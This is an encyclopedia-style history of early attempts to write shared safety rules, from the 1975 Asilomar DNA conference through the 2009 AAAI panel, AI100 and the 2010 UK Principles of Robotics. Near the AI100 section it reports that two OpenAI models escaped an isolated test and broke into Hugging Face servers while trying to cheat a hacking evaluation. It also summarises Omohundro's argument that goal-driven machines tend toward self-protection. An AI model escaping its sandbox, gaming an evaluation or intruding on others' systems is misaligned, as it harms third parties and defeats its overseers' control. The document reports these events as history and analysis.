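# Early attempts to have AI researchers write shared safety guidelines, and what came of them

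## What it takes for researchers to set safety rules for their own field

Safety guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) are written statements for people who research, build or use AI on how to avoid causing harm. Researchers began trying to write such guidelines together around 2008, when the field's main American society convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Several other groups made attempts up to 2013. In 2017 a larger meeting produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 statements that thousands of people have since signed. Companies, governments and international gatherings of scientists have since written more guidelines.

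Asilomar is a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, where molecular biologists met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for a new way of combining genes. People who want scientists to govern their own field have cited that meeting ever since.

Guidelines contain both principles and requirements. A principle states a broad aim without setting a test for whether someone has broken it. A requirement is specific enough that an outsider could tell whether a laboratory or company met it. Biologists included both in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). One principle was that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment, and biologists could disagree in good faith about whether a laboratory's containment does. One requirement was that nobody in a low-risk laboratory may pipette by mouth (draw liquid up a tube by sucking on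 it), which a visitor could check by watching people work.

Principles are still useful. The matching principle gives some direction for experiments that nobody foresaw in 1975, whereas the pipetting rule covers only pipetting. But a principle leaves the judgement to the person whose work it restrains, and it is very hard to enforce until someone writes specific requirements based on it.

### The 1975 Asilomar conference

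Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different sources and joining the pieces. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer in laboratory animals, to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but another scientist raised concerns, and Berg discussed them with colleagues and stopped (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). A year later the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists who heard him at a conference on nucleic acids voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg.

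In July 1974 the committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's biomedical research agency and a major funder, to consider setting up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They could not compel anyone, but according to Grace the whole field kept to the moratorium, including people who disagreed with it.

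NIH set up its committee in October 1974, more than four months before the conference opened, so the body that could turn a recommendation into a rule already existed.

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 from the press. The organisers kept the meeting small and invited people who did recombinant DNA research or were thinking of doing it, people picked by the session chairs, and experts on the hazards. Working groups had drafted papers beforehand. At the end of the third day the organisers wrote a provisional statement, and in the final session the participants argued over it section by section and voted on amendments by a show of hands. Most accepted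 the outcome, but a few, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, voted against the organisers' document.

The biologists agreed on the rules in four days but did not settle who would check compliance. They did not discuss the draft's fifth section, and the organisers left it out of the published statement, partly because it suited mainly American institutions. The organisers attached to their report a separate outline of how compliance might be monitored.

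The published text sorted experiments into four levels of risk and gave each level its own precautions.

| Level | Experiments that belonged there | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal, such as joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection |
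| Low | New kinds of organism that, on the available information, are not appreciably more dangerous than the old, such as bacteria carrying DNA from cold-blooded animals | No mouth pipetting; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| Moderate | Work that might produce an agent with significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption, such as cloning random DNA from mammals | Gloves; filtered vacuum lines; air pressure below that of the surroundings; host organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
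| High | Work in which the disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of waste and exhaust air; rigorously tested hosts |

The conference placed some experiments above these levels and wanted nobody to do them yet: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of culture that could make harmful products. The levels were provisional, and the drafters expected to move experiments up or down as evidence came in.

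The biologists could be this specific because they all knew roughly what a safer laboratory looked like, even though nobody knew the size of the risk. The minimal level was the routine of an ordinary clinical laboratory, and the high level described buildings that engineers had already designed for highly infectious agents. Crippling the bacteria so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory was a more original idea, but the participants could sketch even that in unscheduled workshops between sessions.

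### How recommendations became conditions of funding

The conference could only urge individual scientists to follow its statement until national bodies wrote codes of their own. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes what happened next in the United States. The advisory committee met in San Francisco immediately after the conference and proposed that NIH use the Asilomar recommendations for the time being, and NIH agreed. The committee then spent the rest of 1975 working on more detailed rules. It revised a subcommittee's draft in July and received many critical letters, most of them complaining that the rules were too lax. A second subcommittee wrote another draft, and in December the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item.

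The final guidelines, which the NIH director issued on 23 June 1976, were stricter than the Asilomar statement. That statement had left scientists to test their own weakened bacteria, but NIH required its advisory committee to certify the strains before anyone began an experiment of moderate or high potential risk. NIH also lengthened the list of forbidden experiments.

The bigger change was that NIH would end the grant or contract of anyone who ignored the rules. Universities had to set up biohazard committees, and the scientists who judged a proposal's merit for NIH also reviewed its safety arrangements. A funder's power mattered so much because funders see the plan before an experiment starts and can reject it without going to court, and because universities want to keep their funding. NIH (1976) announced that it would send the guidelines to all of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors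 and ask journal editors to have researchers describe their containment in print.

NIH also said it replaced the voluntary rules because scientists could ignore them without penalty and because it expected the high level of compliance to decline over time. NIH was defending its own decision, and nobody could test its prediction because the binding guidelines took effect after sixteen months. Still, the worry seems reasonable. The moratorium only had to last seven months, until a meeting that might end it, while a standing rule has to keep working as people enter the field who never agreed to it and who may fall behind competitors by following it.

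The guidelines also bound only researchers with federal funding. They were not law, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out, and at first they covered only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded. Members of Congress proposed extending the guidelines to private companies, but no national law passed. Many firms still submitted their work to NIH voluntarily.

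In 1976, NIH knew of no case in which the technique had created a hazardous organism. It loosened the guidelines as evidence accumulated, and Grace writes that by 2015 they placed few constraints on research. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can get a safety rule written and adopted, but much weaker evidence that such a rule prevents disasters, since there may have been no disaster to prevent.

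### Who was missing from the room

According to Grace, the organisers explicitly excluded two subjects that worried people at the time, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of recombinant DNA in weapons. The programme did include a session on ethical and legal concerns, and NIH counted four lawyers among the participants. But the recommendations that the participants voted on were about how to do the experiments safely, not whether society wanted the technology or for what. In July 1975 the general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told David Baltimore, one of the organisers, that the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited making recombinant DNA for use in weapons.

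*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) collects the objections that scholars have since raised to Asilomar. Critics object that the people developing the technology decided what would count as a risk, so regulators and the public came late to a question that experts had already framed. The article's title comes from a charge by Ben Hurlbut, one of the critics, who argued that a shared idea of the public good should shape a technology, and that the people who stand to profit from it should not shape it alone. Critics can also point out that, according to Blue and Hogan, the scientists saw avoiding stringent government regulation as one of Asilomar's successes.

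Berg defended the meeting's narrowness, arguing that it succeeded because the participants stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. His argument is largely convincing, since they agreed on air locks and weakened bacteria in four days but probably would not have agreed on human genetic engineering even with weeks to discuss it. NIH did consult more widely in February 1976, when its director put the draft before an open meeting with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. By then, though, the basic approach was already in place, and the discussion was about how much containment to require.

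The defenders have more trouble answering the conclusions of a workshop on Asilomar's legacy held 25 years later. Many of the original organisers attended, this time alongside philosophers, historians and legal scholars. The participants agreed that the original model no longer suited biotechnology because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests in genetics had undermined the scientists' claim to govern themselves.

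### AI research between 2008 and 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned Grace's history to find out whether the Asilomar story was true and what could be learned from it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) describes the conference as a sometimes-cited example of successful early action by scientists. Grace found a difference that matters for AI researchers' later efforts. The people who called for the moratorium were among the most eminent in molecular biology, whereas AI researchers, she wrote, rarely led action on AI risk.

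Part of the reason is how the field looked around 2010. Academic AI was split into specialties such as computer vision, speech recognition, translation and planning. Researchers in each built systems for one kind of task, and few treated human-level AI as a working goal. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off only from 2012. Robotics overlapped with AI but had its own engineering culture. Because a robot arm can crush a hand, factories had long kept such machines behind fences, and safety standards for them already existed. The newer worries were about robots leaving the factory for homes, hospitals and battlefields. In this respect, roboticists were closer to the biologists of 1975, since they faced a physical hazard and had some established practice for containing it.

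A much smaller group was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace its work in the 2000s mainly through two people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The group's arguments were largely theoretical. In one influential example, the researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Much of this discussion took place in online communities and the group's own research centres. The group had little contact with laboratories that trained vision systems or built robots.

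Nobody in these circles had an equivalent of the NIH to turn to. Science councils, defence agencies, universities and companies all funded AI research, and none of them could set conditions for the whole field. There was also no obvious experiment to postpone, because the people who worried about AGI feared systems that nobody yet knew how to build. Berg's committee, by contrast, could name two procedures that laboratories were about to carry out.

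### Five questions for judging an attempt

The history of recombinant DNA suggests five things to ask of any group that tries to set safety rules for its own field.

1. Did it produce a text?
2. Could an outsider recognise a breach?
3. Did anyone with power over projects adopt the text?
4. Did researchers or developers change what they did?
5. Did later rules draw on it?

Documents are usually enough to answer the questions about a rule's wording, any breaches of it, and its adoption. Anyone can check whether each sentence includes a test for compliance, and a funder or regulator that adopts a rule normally announces it.

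It is much harder to establish whether guidelines changed what researchers did. Guidelines often describe what careful people already do, so a laboratory can comply fully without changing anything. A researcher who quietly drops a risky project leaves no record of it, and companies keep most of their decisions private. Even the evidence from Asilomar is less clear than it looks. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count better physical precautions in laboratories among its most important results. But Grace notes that lax laboratory safety was already an issue before anyone worried about recombinant DNA, so some of the improvement might have come anyway. The moratorium is better evidence, because scientists put off work they wanted to do and had no other obvious reason to wait.

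Influence on later rules is hard to prove because similar texts need not be related. NIH's four containment levels resemble both the four from Asilomar and the four that the US Center for Disease Control had already recommended for known infectious agents. The three texts alone don't show which came from which. Here the historical record helps, because NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations as interim rules and said in 1976 that its own guidelines replaced them. Without such a record, two documents may agree because the same people sat on both committees, or because any sensible drafter would have written the same thing.

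## The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American society. He commissioned a study of how AI might affect society in the long term and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.

AAAI asked its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the possibility that machines would match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to the fear that people would lose control of them. AAAI traced some of that fear to two writers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the idea of a "singularity", a moment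 when smarter-than-human machines would end the human era.

AAAI also asked the panel to consider the value of research guidelines and of policies that would constrain what autonomous systems do, but did not require it to write any guidelines.

### Who took part and how they worked

The panel had 25 members, including the chairs. Among them were Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the whole group as leading AI researchers. Grace's remark that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk needs a small qualification, because some of the most eminent people in the field at least agreed to discuss it on the panel. The people who had done most to argue that AGI was dangerous, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro, were not members.

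The panel's members divided into three groups. David McAllester, who led the research institute TTI-Chicago, chaired the group on the pace of AI, public concerns, control and guidelines. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the group on disruptive advances and their timing, and David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the one on ethical and legal questions.

The panel members talked by email and phone for several months and then met at Asilomar in February 2009. AAAI gives the dates as 21 and 22 February and names 19 of the 25 members as attendees. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they picked Asilomar mainly because it is a fabulous place to sit and reflect, and also for its association with the biologists' conference of 1975. The panel met in private, whereas the biologists had let in the press.

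The public first heard about the discussions that summer. On 15 July, the two chairs and six other members presented highlights in a one-hour session at a large AI conference in Pasadena, according to the programme (IJCAI, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009). Ten days later, The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) reported that scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz told the newspaper that AAAI would have had to make some sort of statement sooner or later, because more and more people were voicing concern about intelligent machines. He said the panel was looking for ways to steer research away from catastrophe, and the newspaper gave the example of doing some research in a high-security laboratory.

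That example seems to be the closest anyone on the panel came to the 1975 containment rules. It does not appear in the interim report.

### What the three groups concluded

Horvitz and Selman published the interim report in August 2009. It is a few pages long and summarises each group's discussion without identifying who argued for what.

McAllester's group reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group thought futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the many ordinary opportunities and problems of putting AI to use.

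The members still agreed on one piece of safety research, which was to develop better methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, so that fewer outcomes would be unexpected. Verifying a system here means establishing, before anyone relies on it, that it will stay within certain limits. Testing alone rarely achieves this, because a system that learns, or that acts in a changing environment, will meet situations that no tester tried. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its possible forms, so that technical work could estimate how likely and how dangerous each was.

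The group's other main recommendation was to tell people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists were comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

Tambe's group recommended more work on using AI to protect privacy, on helping people and machines share a task, and on passing control smoothly between them. It wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, their goals and how uncertain they were. It also warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI in malicious software. The New York Times reported that the researchers had discussed threats to jobs as well, but Horvitz and Selman left jobs out of the interim report.

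Waltz's group asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something harmful that nobody had foreseen, and whether existing law could cope with machines that advise on medical treatment or select targets for weapons. It also discussed machines that appear to care about people but have no such feelings. Horvitz and Selman reported no answers to these questions, but wrote that the field should invest in more research and bring in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

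### Why the panel wrote no guidelines

The interim report contains no guidelines for researchers and no view on whether the field should have any, although AAAI had put that question in the brief. The name of McAllester's group still included the word "guidelines" on AAAI's website and in the July conference programme, but Horvitz and Selman dropped it in August. They mentioned that members had reviewed attempts to write principles for the behaviour of autonomous systems, which they compared to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules that robots in his stories must obey. Unlike the rules biologists wrote in 1975, these were for machines rather than people.

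Horvitz and Selman never said why the guidelines were dropped, but their comparison with 1975 suggests that the members had little to write rules about because no dangerous experiment was in sight. The two had hoped to produce something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report. But the biologists were responding urgently to a new technique, in the middle of a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and many AI scientists openly found its pace disappointing.

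The recent changes the chairs listed partly support the opposite view. They noted that organisations were adopting AI faster, that people were relying more on automation, and that software toolkits would soon make sophisticated methods available to developers well outside the research community. Guidelines are easier to spread while a field is small and its members know one another. Once the toolkits arrived, a rule that AAAI's members had agreed on would have reached a smaller share of the people building AI.

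Berg, an organiser of the 1975 meeting, told the New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opinion hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. The panel followed Berg's advice to talk to the public, but it offered reassurance, whereas his committee had presented a moratorium and a plan for rules.

### The missing final report

Horvitz and Selman wrote in August 2009 that the panel had not yet issued its final report, and the New York Times had told readers to expect a report that year. No final report seems to have followed. AAAI's page on the panel, still online in 2026, offers the chairs' interim report, the slides from Pasadena and a link to the newspaper story. Horvitz referred readers to that page when he looked back on the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Grosz's slides for a 2015 conference, which have the same title,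 gave the page as the address of the "Asilomar study report". A draft may have circulated privately, but Horvitz and Grosz, both panel members, had good reason to cite a finished report and did not.

The panel could have used its final report to explain its reasoning and answer the question about guidelines. AAAI's brief had raised hopes that it would. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blog post, calls the newspaper's account of the meeting rather dull but praises the brief as much more ambitious.

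### The dispute over the panel's reassurance

People who worried about AGI objected that the panel had announced a conclusion but withheld the argument for it. The interim report recommends sharing with the public the rationale for scientists' comfort, but readers who looked for that rationale could not find it.

The objection is a good one, and the interim report strengthens it. Some panel members thought nobody had yet defined an intelligence explosion well enough to study how likely it was. It is hard to see how the same panel could be confident enough to tell the public that one was unlikely.

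The panel had some grounds for its skepticism, mainly that fifty years of work had produced useful tools for particular tasks but nothing close to a general intelligence. Horvitz made a similar argument in a radio interview, comparing the idea that one of his virtual receptionists might take over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a jumbo jet. The members also thought that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention from problems researchers could already work on, such as privacy. Neither the panel nor the people raising the alarm had experiments to support their views.

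These are decent reasons for thinking that AGI was not close in 2009. They are much weaker evidence that people would keep control of it once it arrived, which was what the worried readers wanted to know. The panel could have said that working on the control problem was the best use of the time that slow progress allowed. Its recommendation on verification partly does this.

The members were also less united than the phrase "overall skepticism" suggests. McAllester, who chaired the group that recommended reassurance, told a computer science blogger that machines could outthink humans within a couple of decades and definitely would at some point (*The Singularity*, 2009). He expected two milestones: a computer that people could easily converse with, and an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. When someone later asked him for the panel's rationale, he replied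 that many people had supported the wording but that he personally would not dismiss a chain reaction in the next few decades. Mitchell told the New York Times that he had arrived at Asilomar thinking the well-known prophets of the singularity were far off, and that the meeting made him want to be more outspoken, especially about the personal data that companies and others were collecting. Grosz's 2015 slides list differences of opinion within the AI community about loss of control among the panel's findings, but the interim report did not mention any.

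AI researchers also stood to benefit from a calm public. In 2014 Horvitz worried that anxiety about losing control of machines, which he noted some people considered premature or mistaken, might slow or shut down important research. This interest doesn't make the panel's judgement wrong, but it is another reason the members should have published their argument for others to check.

### How opinion changed by about 2014

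In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings came from outside the field, and the members found them alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

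Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For decades, researchers had built methods for planning, reasoning and decision-making that assumed the machine would be given a description of its surroundings, but nothing could supply one well. Selman gave the example of Stanley, the 2005 self-driving car Thrun worked on, which he described as driving around "blind". Once neural networks could recognise what was in an image or a recording, engineers could connect them to the older methods. The core ideas behind the networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He also pointed to the large engineering teams that companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were now paying for.

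Selman conceded that researchers had not predicted the advance, and that many had moved away from neural networks before it came. This is awkward for the panel, whose comfort had depended so much on the pace of the field. The chairs also had not said in the interim report what kind of progress should make AI researchers less comfortable, so there was no agreed signal to watch for. Grosz's slides give deep learning as an example of a technical surprise that might bring a jump in capabilities, and they present this as one of the panel's findings. But the interim report never mentions deep learning, which was an easy example to pick by 2015.

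Selman's evidence is also thin. He gave no survey or figures to support his "good fraction", and he still listed common sense as an open problem. His example was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", and he asked how a computer would know whether "it" meant the ball or the table. A change of mood among researchers can't show that an intelligence explosion is likely, but it does show that their calm in 2009 was a judgement about the state of AI at that time.

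He acknowledged that researchers who now took human-level AI seriously had no consensus on what to do about it. In 1975, he wrote, the experiments posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, which physical containment could largely address. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but they would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomy too. He thought it more promising for the field to agree on safeguards that developers would add to AI systems, whereas the panel had made no proposal about how people should build AI. The safeguards might be provable limits on a system's behaviour, as in the verification research of 2009, or a separate AI module that monitors the system while it runs.

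### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz had concluded that a single meeting could not deal with the questions the panel had raised, and he looked for an institution that would keep returning to them. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. The programme, called the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is run by a standing committee with rotating members. Every five years the committee recruits a new panel to assess the field and publish recommendations, and it can commission special studies in between. Horvitz's conclusion that one meeting was not enough may partly explain why the 2009 panel never finished its report, although he did not say so. AI100 now describes the panel's questions as too large to settle in one study.

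In his memo Horvitz suggested 18 topics for the programme, including privacy, warfare, the philosophy of mind and loss of control. On loss of control, he asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what research could make it less likely. He thought studies might either show that it was infeasible or produce guidance for reducing the risk. This was more open than the advice of 2009, which had assumed the answer. But he still expected missed opportunities, such as hospitals being slow to use helpful AI, to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced.

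Four of the seven members of the programme's first standing committee had served on the panel, including Horvitz and the committee's chair, Grosz. Sheila McIlraith, who also served on the panel, chairs the committee today.

AI100 has published three reports, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. The second described a turning point at which people had to pay attention to AI's everyday uses and its abuse, according to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils*. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, led the third, which came out on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). It found that risks once regarded as pure science fiction are now emerging and that governments have little consensus on how to govern AI, according to Smith's summary, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered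 the Mainstream* (2026). In 2009 McAllester's group had treated science fiction mostly as a source of mistaken fears.

Unlike the panel, which stopped after one meeting, AI100 has continued, and its reports are a useful record of what well-informed researchers believed at each date. However, it has no power over anyone's project, and five years is a long gap between reports in such a fast-moving field. The 2026 report acknowledged that few people in 2021 had predicted where AI would be five years later.

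Three former panel members, Horvitz, McIlraith and Peter Stone, joined Vincent Conitzer in writing *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a list of priorities for AI research, policy and practice. They wrote that the next several decades may be a turning point for humanity comparable to the industrial revolution. AAAI has since run a second presidential panel, which published a report on 17 topics in March 2025 (AIhub, *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). Its members, as listed by AAAI (2025), include Horvitz, Selman and at least five others from the first panel.

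The panel's best forecast was probably about malicious software. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which anyone had used AI this way, but they described viruses and worms that would learn about people over long periods and then secretly act against them, and they recommended research on defences before any evidence of such crimes appeared. By 2026 the AI100 authors counted cybersecurity as a major area of AI abuse. The panel had pictured people misusing AI, however. In July 2026 two models from the AI company OpenAI got out of an isolated test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae reports that nobody had ordered this and that the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking ability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers it a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant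 loss of control’*. In 2009 separate groups had studied malware and loss of control, and only the malware group had recommended preparing for an attack.

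## The UK Principles of Robotics, 2010

In September 2010, nineteen months after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar, a group in Britain did write guidelines. Two public funders of university research, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), had invited people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science to a retreat on robotics. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) contains the text the group wrote, which consists of five rules for people who design, sell and use robots and seven messages about how roboticists should conduct themselves. Most of the fourteen authors were engineers or computer scientists, but they also included a legal scholar, a philosopher, a specialist in performance and someone from a robotics company.

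*The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) traces the event to the research councils' fear that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Berg had made the same comparison when he commented on the AAAI panel. The organisers told participants that a rejection of robots could seriously threaten the economy. According to Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the principles, the government also wanted to draw media attention away from people who were promoting fear of robots.

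The participants had a different worry, because they had all seen people become confused about what robots are and grow attached to them. They thought companies and governments could exploit this, for instance by blaming a robot for harm its maker had caused. Bryson says the academics raised the issue themselves, knowing it would annoy some of their colleagues.

Nobody had asked the group for a document, whereas the biologists who met in 1975 had a moratorium to resolve. Bryson recalls that the academics wanted something to show for their time, so the group spent much of the final day writing the rules and later extended the commentary by consensus.

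### Why the group rejected Asimov's laws

Under Asimov's laws, a robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would mean harming someone, and it must protect itself unless that would mean harming or disobeying someone. Boden and colleagues thought the laws were too famous to ignore, so they began by explaining why real robots could not follow them.

A robot cannot know all the ways a person might come to harm, and it cannot obey every order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. In Asimov's stories, robots and people often find loopholes in his laws. But the main objection was that the laws bind the robot. Principles of Robotics argued that a robot is a tool, so the law should apply to the people who design, sell and use it.

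According to Bryson, the group wrote its first three rules to correct Asimov's three. A robot cannot be guilty of killing, so the first rule is that people should not design robots as tools for killing. Obedience implies that a robot can choose, so the group asked that robots comply with the law as other technology does. A robot has no self to protect, so the third rule is about protecting people from badly made robots.

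The UK Principles of Robotics correctly made people responsible for the robots of 2010, but addressing the rules to people rather than robots solves only part of the problem. A designer who wants a robot to avoid harming people still has to work out which harms it might cause and how it should interpret an ambiguous order. The principles left that work to engineers and product standards.

### The five rules and what would break them

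The group wrote each rule twice, in a "semi-legal" version and a plainer one for the public, and added a commentary.

The plain version of Rule 1 reads, "Robots should not be designed as weapons, except for national security reasons." The semi-legal version covers robots designed solely or primarily to kill or harm humans. The authors compared robots to knives, which people can use to spread butter or to stab someone. They accepted that a determined user could use almost any robot for violence, so they restricted what a robot is designed for. A company would break the rule by selling householders a robot built mainly to injure burglars, but not by selling a delivery robot that a customer later armed.

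The exception for national security is much harder to apply, because the group did not define it or say who decides when it holds. One reader told Winfield, who also helped write the rules, that it would permit anything in military robotics. He replied in the comments on *Revisiting Asimov* (Winfield, 2011) that the exception was the part he liked least. Armed forces were already using armed robots, and the group feared that roboticists who did military work would otherwise reject all five rules. Bryson adds that most of those present had pacifist leanings but came to think that opening with a rule everyone knew to be false would reduce their influence. In 2023 she wrote that the exception was meant for war and not for policing. The commentary partly supports her, since it condemns killing outside warfare, but a police force could still describe an armed robot as a matter of national security.

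Another group of experts met in Berlin in the same month and wrote a much stricter text about military robots. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which four academics had founded a year earlier, held a workshop there from 20 to 22 September, according to Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots*. The participants included AI researchers, arms-control specialists, human rights advocates and government officials, according to ICRAC's *New York Times* (2010). A majority voted for the Berlin Statement, which ICRAC publishes on the same page as its *Mission Statement* (2009). They called on governments to prohibit the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robots, and to limit the number, range and payload of armed robots that people operate remotely. They held that machines should never decide on the use of force in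 war, but allowed that a treaty might make some exceptions, such as automated systems that protect people from immediate threats. The Berlin Statement would have stopped much of the military work that rule 1 still allowed, but it depended on states agreeing to a treaty, while British roboticists could follow rule 1 immediately.

Under the plain version of Rule 2, which covers responsibility and the law, people should design and operate robots "to comply with existing law, including privacy". The semi-legal version opens with "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and softens the duty to comply by adding "as far as is practicable". The authors knew that few designers set out to break the law, but thought designers needed reminding that a robot which does its task as well as possible may infringe someone's rights. Their example was a robot that watches over a vulnerable person all day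 and sends information to a hospital. The medical benefit has to be weighed against the person's privacy and right to refuse treatment, and the designer might need to delete data after a time or provide an off-switch.

Many breaches of this rule would also breach existing law, so a court could recognise them, and the rule adds few duties. It mainly rules out blaming the robot as an excuse.

Under rule 3, robots are products, and designers should use processes that make them safe and secure, as makers of toys and household appliances already do. The authors wanted the industry to adopt or develop public standards and tests as soon as possible, including tests of whether outsiders could hack a robot. An inspector can check a robot against such a standard, but without one, rule 3 is only a principle, and two engineers could disagree about whether a given process is good enough.

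The group had also considered letting manufacturers or owners build "self-defence" into a robot, such as a taser to stop thieves and vandals. It deleted the phrase that would have ensured this right, explaining that it did not think a robot should ever be armed to protect itself. The group noted that this was stricter than existing law, under which the question would be whether the owner had committed an offence such as assault without a reasonable excuse. The Berlin participants also rejected robots that use force to defend themselves. The British group put its ban only in the commentary, so someone who read only the five rules would not learn that a robot with a taser was unacceptable, unless its main purpose was to hurt people.

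The group found Rule 4, on deception, the hardest to express and spent a long time on its wording. It did not want to ban robot toys and companions, which can comfort people who cannot keep a pet. But it worried that once an owner became attached to such a robot, the manufacturer could claim that the robot had needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. Winfield had in mind children and people with cognitive impairments, and mentioned the Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that needs regular care.

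The two versions of the rule still differ. The plain version says that "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users." The semi-legal version also bans deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users, but adds that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". Suppose a care home gives a robot seal to a woman with dementia, who believes that it is alive and is happier for it. Nobody exploits her, so the home has kept to the plain version, but it may have broken the semi-legal one, depending on what "transparent" means when the user cannot understand the explanation. The Principles say that anyone should be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and ask whether bar-codes, or a database in which a parent could look up what a toy does, might help. A missing bar-code would be easy to spot, but the Principles raise these ideas only as questions.

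Some roboticists objected that a companion robot works only if it deceives people. Bryson answered that this is an empirical claim and probably false, because people become deeply attached to characters in novels while knowing they are invented. She wrote that if experiments showed deception was necessary, people could then debate whether the benefits justified it.

Rule 5 was "It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot." In Britain the vehicle licensing agency keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but nobody has to register as the owner of a dog or cat. The authors preferred a register like the one for cars, because people harmed by a robot would want someone to stop it and might want compensation. They suggested a licence and register for all robots, or only for those that roam outdoors or work in places such as schools and hospitals. Alternatively,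 each robot could come with a searchable online licence naming its designer or manufacturer and the person who acquired it. The registered person would not necessarily bear all the blame, since a designer and a user might share it, but victims would know whom to contact first.

This principle is the closest of the five to a requirement, because an outsider could pick a robot and try to trace its owner. Bryson noted in 2016 that drones had since made tracing owners a problem and that some countries had begun to require licences for them. She did not claim that those countries had got the idea from the retreat.

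### The seven messages

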